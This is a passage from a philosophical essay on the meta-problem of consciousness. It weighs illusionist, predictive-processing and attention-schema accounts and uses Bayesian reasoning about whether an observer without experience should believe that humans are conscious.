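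These results show that a model of attention is useful, but none of the networks reported being aware of a golf ball, let alone being puzzled by that awareness. Chalmers complains that Graziano says little about why the model would represent awareness as non-physical rather than just leave out the physical details. The body schema presumably leaves out most of what happens in the muscles, yet people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano and Webb's partial answer is that attention is invisible and has no sharp borders or precise location. People can see and touch their arms, so they have other ways to find out what arms are.

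Another difficulty is that everyone directs their attention, so if an attention schema were enough to make people think that experience couldn't be physical, nearly everyone should think so. But most participants in Díaz's first two studies were willing to say that pain is just brain activity. The observer can therefore use the theory to explain "I am aware of the apple" fairly well, but problem reports less well.

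### Guesses that seem certain

In *Bayesing Qualia*, Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019) try to explain the puzzlement directly. They start from the idea that the brain guesses what is causing the signals from the senses, predicts what signals should come next, and revises its guesses when the predictions fail. On this view, the guesses form a hierarchy, from simple features such as colours and edges to whole objects and situations.

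Suppose a woman sees a tomato on a table under a lamp. Her brain's guess that it is a tomato could be wrong, since it might be made of wax, or the lamp might be tinted. Either way, something looks red to her. Clark and colleagues argue that brains like ours come to treat middle-level guesses, such as the one about redness, as especially certain. They also argue that a sufficiently advanced creature can tell that these guesses don't fully determine what is out in the world. It is then sure of something that doesn't seem to be a fact about the tomato or the lamp. It represents this as special and irreducible, and becomes more and more puzzled.

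This account handles the comparison with beliefs well. The belief that Paris is in France is about the world and would be false if the world were different, so it lacks the combination of features that is supposed to cause the trouble. Arithmetic may also support the account, although it could be raised as an objection, since people are certain that 7 + 5 = 12 whatever the world is like. Plenty of people also think that numbers aren't physical.

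The evidence for this proposal comes from research on the brain as a guessing machine, which is mostly about how people perceive things. That research could be entirely right without explaining why anyone finds perception mysterious. Deane (2021) also notes in *Consciousness in active inference* that it is unclear whether this general approach can provide a theory of consciousness itself. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for the meta-problem, since an explanation of the reports needn't also explain experience.

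Readers also disagree about whether Clark and colleagues leave any experience to be explained. Clark and colleagues say that qualia are an illusion if the word means raw data, but that their view is also "a revisionary kind of qualia realist" one, on which the brain infers qualia much as it infers dogs, cats and vicars. Isaac and Michael quote these passages in an argument on The Philosophy Forum. Isaac took them to mean that people only seem to have qualia, and Michael that people have qualia but misunderstand what they are. The observer could accept the whole mechanism and still not know whether Isaac or Michael was right.

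### Qualities that introspection invents

The illusionist philosopher Keith Frankish thinks that humans have no phenomenal consciousness, and that introspection misrepresents ordinary physical states of the brain as experiences. Instead of the hard problem, illusionists have to solve what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why people seem to themselves to have experiences.

Chalmers thinks one of the more promising solutions is an analogy with colour, proposed by Derk Pereboom and others. Vision has to keep track of which surfaces are alike, but it has no information about how they reflect light. It would be efficient to give each surface a position on a few simple scales, such as red to green, blue to yellow and dark to bright. Surfaces then seem to have simple qualities unrelated to their physical structure, even if no surface really has them. Introspection may do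 the same with brain states. It has to track which are alike but has no access to neurons, so it labels them with simple qualities. If the brain then reports what the labels represent, a person will say that pain has a quality that no physical description captures.

This explains why beliefs are less puzzling. Introspection can identify a belief by its content, such as that Paris is in France, so it doesn't need to invent a quality for the belief. But Chalmers points out that many philosophers don't think experiences *seem* to have such qualities. When they look at grass, the only green they notice is the green of the grass. He suggests that introspection may instead invent a simple relation, so that the complicated process of perceiving the grass seems to be a simple state of being aware of it.

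The colour analogy also doesn't explain why many people will accept that grass isn't really green in the way it looks, but hardly anyone will accept that they have never felt pain. François Kammerer argues that this is because people think of an illusion as a state that affects them just as a correct perception would, but without the thing perceived. A correct perception of a pain would involve being in pain, so an illusion of pain seems to require a real one, and illusionism sounds incoherent. Chalmers replies that even when nobody uses the word "illusion", people are just as reluctant to accept that they have no experiences.

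Some evidence suggests that mechanisms of this kind can produce sentences like those in human reports of consciousness. Shlegeris's small program, which left open whether Bob and Jane had the same qualia, drew partly on Kammerer's ideas. But it reproduced only a few simple features of human reports, and nobody has built a system from these principles that talks about consciousness as people do.

The word "illusionism" also covers a milder view, on which experience exists but isn't quite what it seems. For example, people might have real pains and be wrong only in thinking that pains aren't physical. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classifies the attention schema theory as illusionist, and adds that an AI system with the right schema might report, without lying, that it has a mind focused on the user's words. Chalmers says that Graziano, who proposed the theory, has resisted the label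 and rejected the stronger view. If the milder view is true, humans are conscious, so an observer should not assume that every theory called illusionist denies human consciousness.

Chalmers expects a full solution to combine several of these ideas, but says his own combination is in some ways closer to a detailed description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. The observer therefore has plausible accounts of why people report awareness and find it hard to describe, but less complete accounts of why some people think awareness can't be physical.

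### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Long before he named the meta-problem, Chalmers had argued in *The Conscious Mind* that a solution to it would be awkward for his own view. He called the difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment. (By a "judgment" he means a brain state that disposes someone to say certain things, so a zombie can have one.) The paradox comes from four claims, each of which he thinks is probably true:

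1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts logically determine what people judge about consciousness.
3. The physical facts don't logically determine whether anyone is conscious.
4. People know that they are conscious.

The first two claims imply that Chalmers's judgment that he is conscious has a physical explanation. According to the third, that explanation doesn't imply that he *is* conscious. His experience is therefore irrelevant to explaining why he says he has it, and it is hard to see how he can know about it.

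Chalmers's zombie twin, who writes the same chapters as Chalmers, illustrates the problem. The twin argues with zombie materialists, who are right about their world, and expresses pity for his own zombie twin.

When people know something, what they know about usually helps explain why they believe it. People believe in stars partly because there are stars. Chalmers contrasts this with beliefs in gods and UFOs, which may be explainable without any gods or UFOs. He says the most powerful argument for denying consciousness comes from the parallel with religious belief. But he thinks this parallel fails, as does the one with the vital spirit, because experience is itself one of the things that need explaining.

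The outside observer can't give that answer, so for it human experience really is in the same position as gods and UFOs.

### The debunking argument

In 2018 Chalmers turned the paradox into a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from:

1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness, and it is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, people aren't justified in holding those beliefs.
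3. So people aren't justified in believing that they are conscious.

Philosophers have used similar arguments against religion and objective moral truths. They reason that if a belief would have arisen whether or not it was true, it could be right only by luck.

The conclusion is about whether beliefs about consciousness are justified, so it leaves open whether people are conscious. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* makes this point against illusionists, arguing that the most defensible form of their argument undermines beliefs about experience without showing that experience doesn't exist. To reach that further conclusion, an illusionist can argue that if something independent of consciousness explains people's intuitions about it, it would be too great a coincidence for those intuitions to be correct. Yudkowsky objected to the same coincidence, and rejecting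 it can equally lead someone to conclude that consciousness must help to cause the intuitions.

An explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness can leave out the word "consciousness" without undermining those beliefs. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles and light, without mentioning a table. That wouldn't undermine the belief, because the particles make up the table and the table helps to cause the belief. Chalmers thinks that to be "independent" of consciousness, an explanation would also have to describe processes that consciousness neither causes nor makes up.

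Chalmers uses this to defend a view he calls realizationism, on which consciousness *realises* the mechanism that produces the reports. A description of a computer program needn't mention silicon, even though silicon runs the program in an actual computer. Similarly, a topic-neutral explanation might describe what a mechanism in the brain does without saying that experience does it. If experience plays this role, the explanation is incomplete and the debunking argument fails. Chalmers admits that it still seems lucky that experience, and not something else, plays the role. Hedda Hassel Mørch's view could remove the luck, because she thinks that experiences are by nature causal powers, and on a strong version of her view nothing else could play the same role.

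Someone could also reply that humans have justification that doesn't depend on how their beliefs arose. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that having an experience itself justifies the belief that one is having it. His zombie twin has no experiences, so it has less evidence for the same claims. Bayne, in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, objects that Chalmers can't show that only acquaintance with experience could make such judgments certain.

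Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, offers epiphenomenalists a related reply, based on the theory that a thought about a feeling contains a sample of it. If a belief about an itch contains an itch, a zombie can't have the same belief. The philosopher Robert Kirk had argued that this couldn't work if experiences have no effects. He imagined that the brain also produces tiny patterns of electricity that match its activity but do nothing. Nobody could notice or think about these currents, and Kirk saw no reason why an itch with no effects would be different. Yetter-Chappell answers that experiences, unlike the currents, are part of the person who has them.

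Even if Yetter-Chappell is right, the outside observer is no better off. When a man says "Itchiness feels like this", his belief may contain an itch, but the observer receives only the sounds that it would also receive from his zombie twin. Whatever else justifies his belief can't be passed on by talking. So he could know that he is conscious while the observer has no good reason to believe him.

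Realizationism is more useful to the observer, because it concerns what could have produced the sounds.

### What an explanation does to the numbers

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that humans are conscious. It thinks they would talk about experience as they do with probability 0.9 if they are conscious and 0.1 if they aren't. After hearing them talk, its probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

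The observer then discovers a mechanism that would make creatures without experience talk like this with probability 0.9. The talk is now equally likely whether or not humans are conscious, so the probability that they are goes back to 0.3. If the mechanism only partly explains the talk, the probability falls somewhere between 0.3 and its previous value.

| Probability of the talk without consciousness | Likelihood ratio | Probability that humans are conscious |
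|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 |

The proposed solutions to the meta-problem probably justify one of the middle rows for problem reports, and something nearer the bottom row for "I am aware of the apple". In 1996 Chalmers gave a reason to expect a figure near the bottom for both. He imagined a robot that sees a red tricycle but has no access to its own sensors, so when asked how it knows that it sees the tricycle, it can only say that it just does. He thought a reflective robot might soon wonder why red looks the way it does, and concluded that claims about consciousness aren't surprising, even though consciousness itself is. As with Alexander's zombies, though, it is easier to see why the robot couldn't explain how it knows than why it would wonder about red.

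The observer can't move down the table just by finding the mechanism in human brains. Suppose that a creature with language talks about experience if and only if it has an attention schema. Then the probability that humans have a schema is 0.9 if they are conscious and 0.1 if they aren't, the same as the probabilities for the talk. When the observer looks inside a human brain and finds the schema, it learns nothing it couldn't have inferred from the talk, so it should stay at 0.79. The probability that humans are conscious falls only when the observer learns that creatures without experience would be likely to have a schema too.

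The experiments with artificial networks suggest that a model of attention helps almost anything that has to direct its attention or cooperate, so evolution might well have produced one in creatures that felt nothing. But the experiments show this directly only if the networks themselves have no experience. Tests on boxed machines have the same difficulty.

Realizationism makes the cancellation less exact. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.2 to the idea that only experience could realise the mechanism, whether or not humans are conscious. If the idea is true, creatures without experience would practically never talk as humans do. If it is false, they would do so with probability 0.9. The probability of the talk without consciousness is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and the observer's probability that humans are conscious ends at about 0.35 instead of 0.3. The same applies if the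 mechanism *is* experience, as some identity theorists might say. The explanation cancels the evidence completely only if the observer is certain that the mechanism could run without experience.

### Does simplicity count against consciousness?

None of these calculations lowers the observer's credence below 0.3. But many people feel they should reject a belief once they can explain it without assuming it is true. Chalmers comes close to recommending this when he writes that if people's immediate evidence didn't rule out that they were zombies, they should conclude that they *are* zombies, since this gives "a much simpler view of the world". He thinks their evidence does rule it out. But the outside observer's evidence doesn't rule out that humans are zombies, so it seems the observer should accept the simpler view.

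But the observer may already have taken simplicity into account. It gave human consciousness a probability of 0.3 before it heard any reports, and if it prefers simple theories, that preference should have influenced the figure. The reports then raised the probability to 0.79 because consciousness would help explain them. When the observer finds another explanation, the probability returns to 0.3. Lowering it further because consciousness now has nothing to explain would count simplicity twice.

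Debunking arguments about UFOs feel stronger than this because people start with a much lower probability. Suppose a woman gives alien visitors a probability of 1 in 10,000, reads some eyewitness reports that seem fifty times as likely if the visitors are real, and rises to about 1 in 200. She then learns that weather balloons would have led to the same reports, so she goes back to 1 in 10,000 and reasonably says that there are no alien visitors. Learning about the balloons removed her evidence for visitors without giving her any evidence against them. She rejects them because she already thought they were unlikely before she read the reports.

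An observer that forgot about simplicity when it set its probability that humans are conscious at 0.3 should correct the mistake, whether or not humans report being conscious. The size of the correction depends on which theories make up the 0.3. Suppose half of it belongs to theories on which experience is something extra, connected to the brain by special laws, and half to theories on which experience is a brain process. A preference for simplicity counts against the theories that need special laws. If the observer cuts their weight to a tenth, its probability that humans are conscious falls from 0.3 to about 0.19.

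Simplicity seems a weaker objection to theories on which experience is a brain process. Two observers could agree about every neuron in a human brain and disagree only about whether one of its processes is an experience. The observer who thinks it is doesn't claim that the brain contains anything extra.

The observer has a decent case for doubting inert experiences and giving the extra laws less weight, and it had that case before anyone explained the reports. If it ignored simplicity here, it would have no reason to dismiss Kirk's currents, or any number of other things that do nothing and leave no trace, and it would be odd to take all of those seriously. It is still fair to question this use of simplicity. Scientists trust simplicity partly because simple theories have often gone on to make good predictions, but theories with and without inert experiences predict exactly the same behaviour,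 so no past success of this kind shows which is more likely to be true.

A complete physical explanation can still provide some new evidence against consciousness, because it rules out interactionist theories, on which experience interferes with the brain. In an earlier example, ruling them out lowered the probability of consciousness from 0.3 to 0.22. But the explanation has to be physical. Chalmers points out that if a non-physical mind always carried out a particular computation, someone could explain human behaviour by describing the computation without saying what carried it out. An observer with only this kind of topic-neutral explanation couldn't rule out such a mind without checking whether neurons carried out the whole computation.

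## What an observer gains from having experience

Few people who read about the attention schema stop believing that their friends feel pain. They can accept a full explanation of what their friends say and keep the belief, because it never rested only on those reports. Unlike an observer that has no experience, each of them also has their own case, in which they seem to know that a human brain comes with experience.

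### How people reason about other minds

In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave what became the traditional answer to the problem of other minds. Other people have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him, so he inferred by analogy that they have feelings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out three objections. First, nobody could check the conclusion, since someone who shared a friend's headache would just have their own headache. Second, the argument generalises from a single case. Third, Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, denied that people learn what feelings are from their own case.

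The first objection, that the conclusion can't be checked directly, is weak because scientists accept many such conclusions. The second, that it generalises from a single case, is more serious. A. J. Ayer replied that each person has observed thousands of links between their own feelings and behaviour. But all of those links come from one person, so they don't show that anyone else's behaviour comes with feelings.

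In 1984, Robert Pargetter tried to avoid relying on the single case of one's own mind. He argued that people should believe in other minds for the same reason that physicists believe in electrons, which is that they best explain what we observe. He considered several rival explanations and found them all implausible, including the ideas that God works other people like puppets, that only Pargetter's own behaviour has mental causes, and that other people have minds of an entirely different kind.

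Even Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, doubts that anyone will find a better solution to the problem than this argument. But it relies on the reasoner's own experience without mentioning it, so it suits the outside observer less well than it seems to. Pargetter's list of rival explanations leaves out the one that matters most to the observer, that nobody has experiences and brain processes cause all the behaviour. Pargetter could ignore that rival because he knew that he had experiences himself. Calling it implausible that he alone has a mind also assumes that he has one.

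Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that the behaviour people ordinarily see isn't enough, and that they also have to draw on their own case. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says this is clearest for properties such as the hurtfulness of pain. From behaviour, someone could infer that burns put people into a state that makes them cry out, but not that the state hurts. Melnyk thought a full answer would probably need to combine several approaches.

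Elliott Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, asks how much a person's own case adds to what they can learn from another person's behaviour. He thinks it adds nothing until we make assumptions about how the two people are related. For example, it seems sensible to infer from your own belly button that other people have one, but silly to infer from your purple bow tie that they own one too.

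For relatives, Sober finds the missing assumption in evolution. Suppose two people wince when they burn themselves, and that their remote ancestors did not. If both wince because of pain, the mechanism could have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If one winces because of pain and the other because of some substitute, two mechanisms must have evolved. Under fairly modest assumptions, chiefly that a trait is more probable in a descendant if the ancestor had it, Sober shows that

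$$\Pr(\text{I have pain} \mid \text{you have pain}) > \Pr(\text{I have pain} \mid \text{you have the substitute})$$

My pain is therefore evidence of yours. Sober adds that the argument still works if pain is a side effect of the brain state that causes the wince, so an epiphenomenalist can use it.

Of these three arguments, the observer can use only Pargetter's unchanged. Mill's needs a first case, which the observer lacks. Sober's would let the observer conclude that humans, and perhaps chimpanzees, probably all have experience or all lack it, but not which. Sober also admits that judging whether a trait runs in families may require some opinion about who has it. He can reasonably start with such opinions, but the observer would have to get them from humans.

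The observer can still ask whether experience is the best explanation of human behaviour. It was already asking this about human reports of consciousness, and the answer still depends on whether those reports would be surprising if humans had no experience.

### What one case is worth

Suppose there are only two possible laws, and they are equally probable. Under the first, brains of the human kind have experience. Under the second, they don't. The outside observer knows what kind of brain humans have and gives human experience a probability of 0.5. A woman who knows that she has such a brain and that she has experience can rule out the second law:

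$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

She can now be certain that everyone else with a human brain has experience, even people who have never mentioned it. An observer without experience can't reach this conclusion by studying more brains, because both laws predict the same brains.

Her own case also changes what she can learn from reports. Suppose she hears a voice on the radio and gives the speaker a 0.5 chance of having a brain organised like hers. When the voice talks about experience, that chance rises to 0.9. An observer without experience that gave both kinds of brain a 0.3 chance of having it would learn nothing about experience from this. But she knows that brains like hers have experience. If she gives other brains a 0.3 chance, her probability that the speaker has experience rises from 0.65 to 0.93, a likelihood ratio of about 7.

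However, the example with two laws assumes that all human brains are alike in whatever matters to experience. Philosophy Talk illustrates the worry about small samples with two hundred similar cars on a freeway. If one has a box of Kleenex on the front seat, it would be rash to infer that the others do too. Sober answers that the real issue is how similar the cases are, not the size of the sample. If we draw a green ball from one urn, what we learn about a second urn depends on how similar the two are. Drawing a thousand more balls from the first won't help if the urns are unrelated. But a sceptic who says that we can learn nothing about one person's mind from another's is also making a factual claim, that minds are like unrelated urns.

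Adding a third law shows how much this matters. Suppose the woman gives a probability of 0.4 to the law that all human brains have experience, 0.4 to the law that none do, and 0.2 to a law that ties experience to some hidden feature that one person in ten has. Before she considers her own case, the probability that a given neighbour has experience is 0.42. If she thinks of herself as a randomly chosen person, her experience rules out the second law and is strong evidence against the third, since she would probably have lacked the feature if the third were true. The probability that the neighbour has experience then rises to about 0.96.

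She may be wrong to think of herself that way. Perhaps only someone with experience could have been in her position of considering what it feels like to be her. Her experience would then be no more surprising under the third law than under the first, and her figure for the neighbour would rise only to 0.70. The third law would be just as probable if the hidden feature were much rarer. This is the strongest form of the small-sample worry, but it requires her to take seriously a hidden feature for which she has no evidence.

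A *conscious* observer from another planet would gain less from its own experience than a human observer does. Sober says that different neural machinery undermines the inference from one creature to another, and he suspects that a person's own case provides no justification for conclusions about creatures that share no ancestor with that person. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) are more optimistic in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They think humans are entitled to assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, because it would be hard to explain why humans should be special.

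Sober is right that shared ancestry can't help here, but if psychophysical laws hold everywhere, the same law might cover both an alien species and humans. Suppose an alien thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a single law gives experience to both species or to neither, and a 0.6 chance that the two cases are independent. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that each species has experience. If it finds that it has experience, its probability that humans do too rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

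But if the alien finds that it has *no* experience, the same reasoning lowers its probability that humans have experience to 0.3. An outside observer with no experience that accepted Schwitzgebel and Pober's principle would therefore have a reason to think humans aren't conscious, since it would be odd for humans to be special. This reason is modest because the observer has never been human, and if Sober is right about unrelated species, the observer's own lack of experience isn't evidence about humans.

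### What Thomson's aliens leave out

Eric Thomson describes such observers in *Aliens versus Materialists (Part I)* (The Brains Blog, 2012). His aliens have no experiences and no concept of experience. They come to Earth to study cats, which are conscious but have no concept of consciousness either.

The aliens discover that a cat's brain has two systems. One builds a small, unified picture of what is happening nearby, and the aliens call its contents "smonscious". The other holds far more information but doesn't bring it together. Disrupting the first system is disastrous for a cat, so the aliens never suspect that it is a by-product with no function. In time they can describe a cat's mental life as it happens, saying, for example, that the cat is smonscious of a nearby mouse's smell but not of a dog's bark. Their descriptions match the cat's experiences perfectly without ever mentioning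 experience.

Thomson's materialist says the aliens have left nothing out, because experiences are a certain kind of brain process and the aliens have found and described those processes.

In *Aliens versus Materialists (Part II)*, the antimaterialist replies that the aliens have left out the most essential fact, that there is something it is like for a cat to be smonscious. The materialist answers that "smonscious" and "conscious" are two concepts of one property, so the aliens lack only a concept. The antimaterialist finds this unsatisfying because the aliens are supposed to understand cats at every level. It is as if a botanist claimed to know everything about how plants reproduce but had no idea what pollen was.

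Comparing the aliens to a botanist who has never heard of pollen isn't quite fair to the materialist, because the botanist will make mistakes about which plants set seed, whereas the aliens make no mistakes about cats. But in *Aliens versus materialists (Part III)*, Thomson explains that the antimaterialist expects the aliens only to realise that a cat has some experience, not to learn what red looks like to it.

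Thomson chose cats because they don't talk about their experiences. If the aliens studied humans, they might pick up the concept of experience from human talk, which he regards as "a cheat". In the final part, he lets them discover experience through a simulation instead. The outside observer does hear human talk, so Thomson's story shows what that talk might add. It never occurs to the aliens that cats might be conscious, so they never doubt it either. Reading a human library would give them a new hypothesis about smonsciousness, that it feels like something. But they could already predict everything a cat does without this hypothesis, so they would need some other reason to believe it.

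A commenter called Bill suggested that consciousness and smonsciousness should count as the same thing if no experiment can distinguish them. Thomson agreed that no experiment could, but wanted to keep both concepts, partly because people use the idea of experience in empathy and moral reasoning. That is a good reason for humans to keep the word "pain", but it doesn't give the aliens a reason to think that cats feel pain.

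Given the materialist's reply, a woman who knows that her own smonscious states are experiences could tell the aliens, "That process you found is what I call feeling." If the aliens believed her, they would have the missing connection. But her statement is another human report, and they would have to decide whether to trust it.

### Is there a first-person datum?

*Why and How We Are Not Zombies*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1995), gives a similar account of what science leaves out. Harnad imagines scientists building a robot that can do everything a human can. Their theory would predict everything the robot did, whether or not it felt anything, so they could never know if it was conscious. Quarks are unobservable too, but physicists accept them because theories with quarks predict things that theories without them don't. Harnad thinks a complete theory of human abilities would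 explain every piece of data except one, the existence of consciousness, which each person can observe only in their own case.

Harnad still suspects that anything with the full range of human abilities would be conscious. He takes some comfort from evolution, which could select only for what creatures did, not for what they felt. He can do so because he knows from his own case that evolution still produced at least one creature with feelings. The outside observer, who has no such case to draw on, knows only that evolution produced creatures that do what humans do.

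In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Fred Dretske doubts that people observe this extra datum in any ordinary sense. He accepts that they know they are conscious but asks how. A man reading a newspaper sees the newspaper, which would be just the same if he didn't see it, but he doesn't see his own seeing.

Dretske thinks feeling pain may be no different, even though a zombie has no pain to feel. He compares pains to "crocks", his word for rocks that you, in particular, are looking at. There are no crocks in a world where you see nothing, so finding one would prove that you can see. But a crock looks exactly like any other rock. Pain may be similar. Without the awareness, what remains is what he calls "protopain", which has every property that a person notices in a pain except that the person is aware of it. A zombie could have protopain too.

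Most people will want to say that they notice the hurting itself. *How to Know That You’re Not a Zombie* (2024) develops this kind of reply with an idea from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy. On this view, awareness is "self luminous", so a person who is aware of a tree is also implicitly aware of being aware. If that is right, people don't need to observe their awareness the way they observe a tree. An illusionist will answer that a brain could represent itself as self-luminous whether or not it was.

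The dispute affects the calculation with two laws. The woman became certain of the first law because the second gave her experience a probability of zero. But in Chalmers's sense of the word, her *judgement* that she has experience is a brain state, and her brain would produce it under either law. If the judgement is all she has, as illusionists think, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her probability for the first law should stay at 0.5, like the outside observer's. Chalmers says she has more than the judgement because she is acquainted with the experience itself.

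She might compromise by treating introspection as an instrument that could be faulty. Suppose she thinks a brain like hers would certainly make the judgement with experience, and has a 0.1 chance of making it without. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and her probability for the first law rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, which seems sensible for a cautious person. But an outside observer that shared her estimates would reach the same figure by hearing her sincerely say that she was conscious. If introspection is only an instrument, all she gains from being the one who has the experience is that she needn't worry about whether she is lying.

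She therefore has an advantage over the observer only if her experience justifies her belief directly. *Renewed Acquaintance* defends a modest view, on which the experience itself is part of a person's grasp of it in some introspective judgements. This could give her better evidence than the observer has, though she could still be mistaken.

Any appeal to acquaintance still faces the paradox of phenomenal judgment, because if experience has no physical effects, the woman's acquaintance with it can't lead her to write "1" at the end of her calculation. People's confidence that they are acquainted with their experiences also gives the outside observer no new evidence, since a brain that misrepresented itself would produce the same confidence.

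### Whether the observer knows that it has no experience

An observer without experience could also make the woman's judgement about itself. Dennett's zimboes believe that they are conscious. An observer built like one would look inward, conclude that it had experiences, and rule out any law under which its kind of brain had none. If the same law covered its brain and human brains, it would become certain that humans were conscious too. It might be right about humans, but it would have relied on the false premise that it had experiences itself.

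Observers that have no experience but believe they do might be common. Conscious Entities (2015) describes Scott Bakker's Blind Brain Theory, according to which brains have very little information about themselves, can't tell how much is missing, and so mistake the gaps for real features of the mind. Bakker expects intelligent aliens to have evolved the same limitation. If he is right, an observer that evolved would probably believe it was conscious whether or not it was, and would never think of itself as an outsider to consciousness.

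An observer might even lose its experiences without noticing. In The Splintered Mind (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel discusses someone whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon parts. Many people think the person would notice if their experience started to fade. Schwitzgebel, who has argued against this with Ned Block, points out that the new parts would send introspection the same inputs as the old ones, so the person would be "none the wiser". Someone whose experience had faded completely would still use their own case as evidence about other people.

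An observer could also make the opposite mistake and deny experiences it has. It may read human descriptions of pain and colour, search its own mind, and honestly report that it finds nothing like them. But it could still be like one of Thomson's scientifically gifted cats, which have experiences but have never formed a concept of them. Thomson asks readers who can't imagine scientists without experience to picture a community of radical behaviourists who study brains but lack the concept of consciousness. These people would have headaches, but might sincerely deny that there was anything to report beyond a tendency to hold their heads.

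The observer's denial is therefore the same kind of evidence as human claims, and just as open to question. In the earlier example, if the observer is sure that it has no experience, its probability that humans have experience is 0.3. If it is only 80% sure, the probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.38. If it decides it can't judge its own case at all, the probability goes back to 0.5.

### Reading one's own experience into other people's words

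People also interpret another system's first-person speech through their own experience, which Khadangi (2026) calls "human projective introspection" in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*. In his example, a language model writes of a vague unease at the thought of being erased. A reader knows what unease is like and supplies the feeling that makes the sentence moving, so the sentence seems to come from someone who feels it.

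Khadangi thinks this helps people mistake a convincing first-person performance for a conscious subject. He cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most participants thought there was some chance that ChatGPT has experience. Those who used it more often gave a higher chance. Frequent users may have learned something about what ChatGPT can do, but they can learn little from familiarity alone about whether it feels anything.

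People also use projection to apply their own case to others, so it isn't always a mistake. The woman with the radio projects when she hears a stranger describe a toothache, and she is entitled to as long as the words make it more likely that the speaker has a brain like hers. If she learns that the voice might belong to a language model trained on human writing, so that a speaker without such a brain would be just as likely to say these things, she can no longer learn anything about the speaker's brain from the words. Her probability that the speaker has experience then stays at 0.65 instead of rising to 0.93.

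She may not notice the difference, because the words will move her just as much. Projection becomes a bias when she counts that reaction as further evidence. Her recognition depends on the words and on her own memories of toothache, and it would be equally strong whoever had produced the words, so it should add no evidence once she has taken the words into account.

Khadangi says that human reports deserve more weight because of the evidence that surrounds them, including people's behaviour, brains and development. An observer without experience can collect all of this evidence, and it has no experiences of its own to project onto what people say. But humans know what the evidence indicates partly because they have matched it with their own experiences. Someone who has burnt their hand knows that pain usually accompanies a blister and a yelp, while the observer knows only that the blister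 and the yelp occur together.
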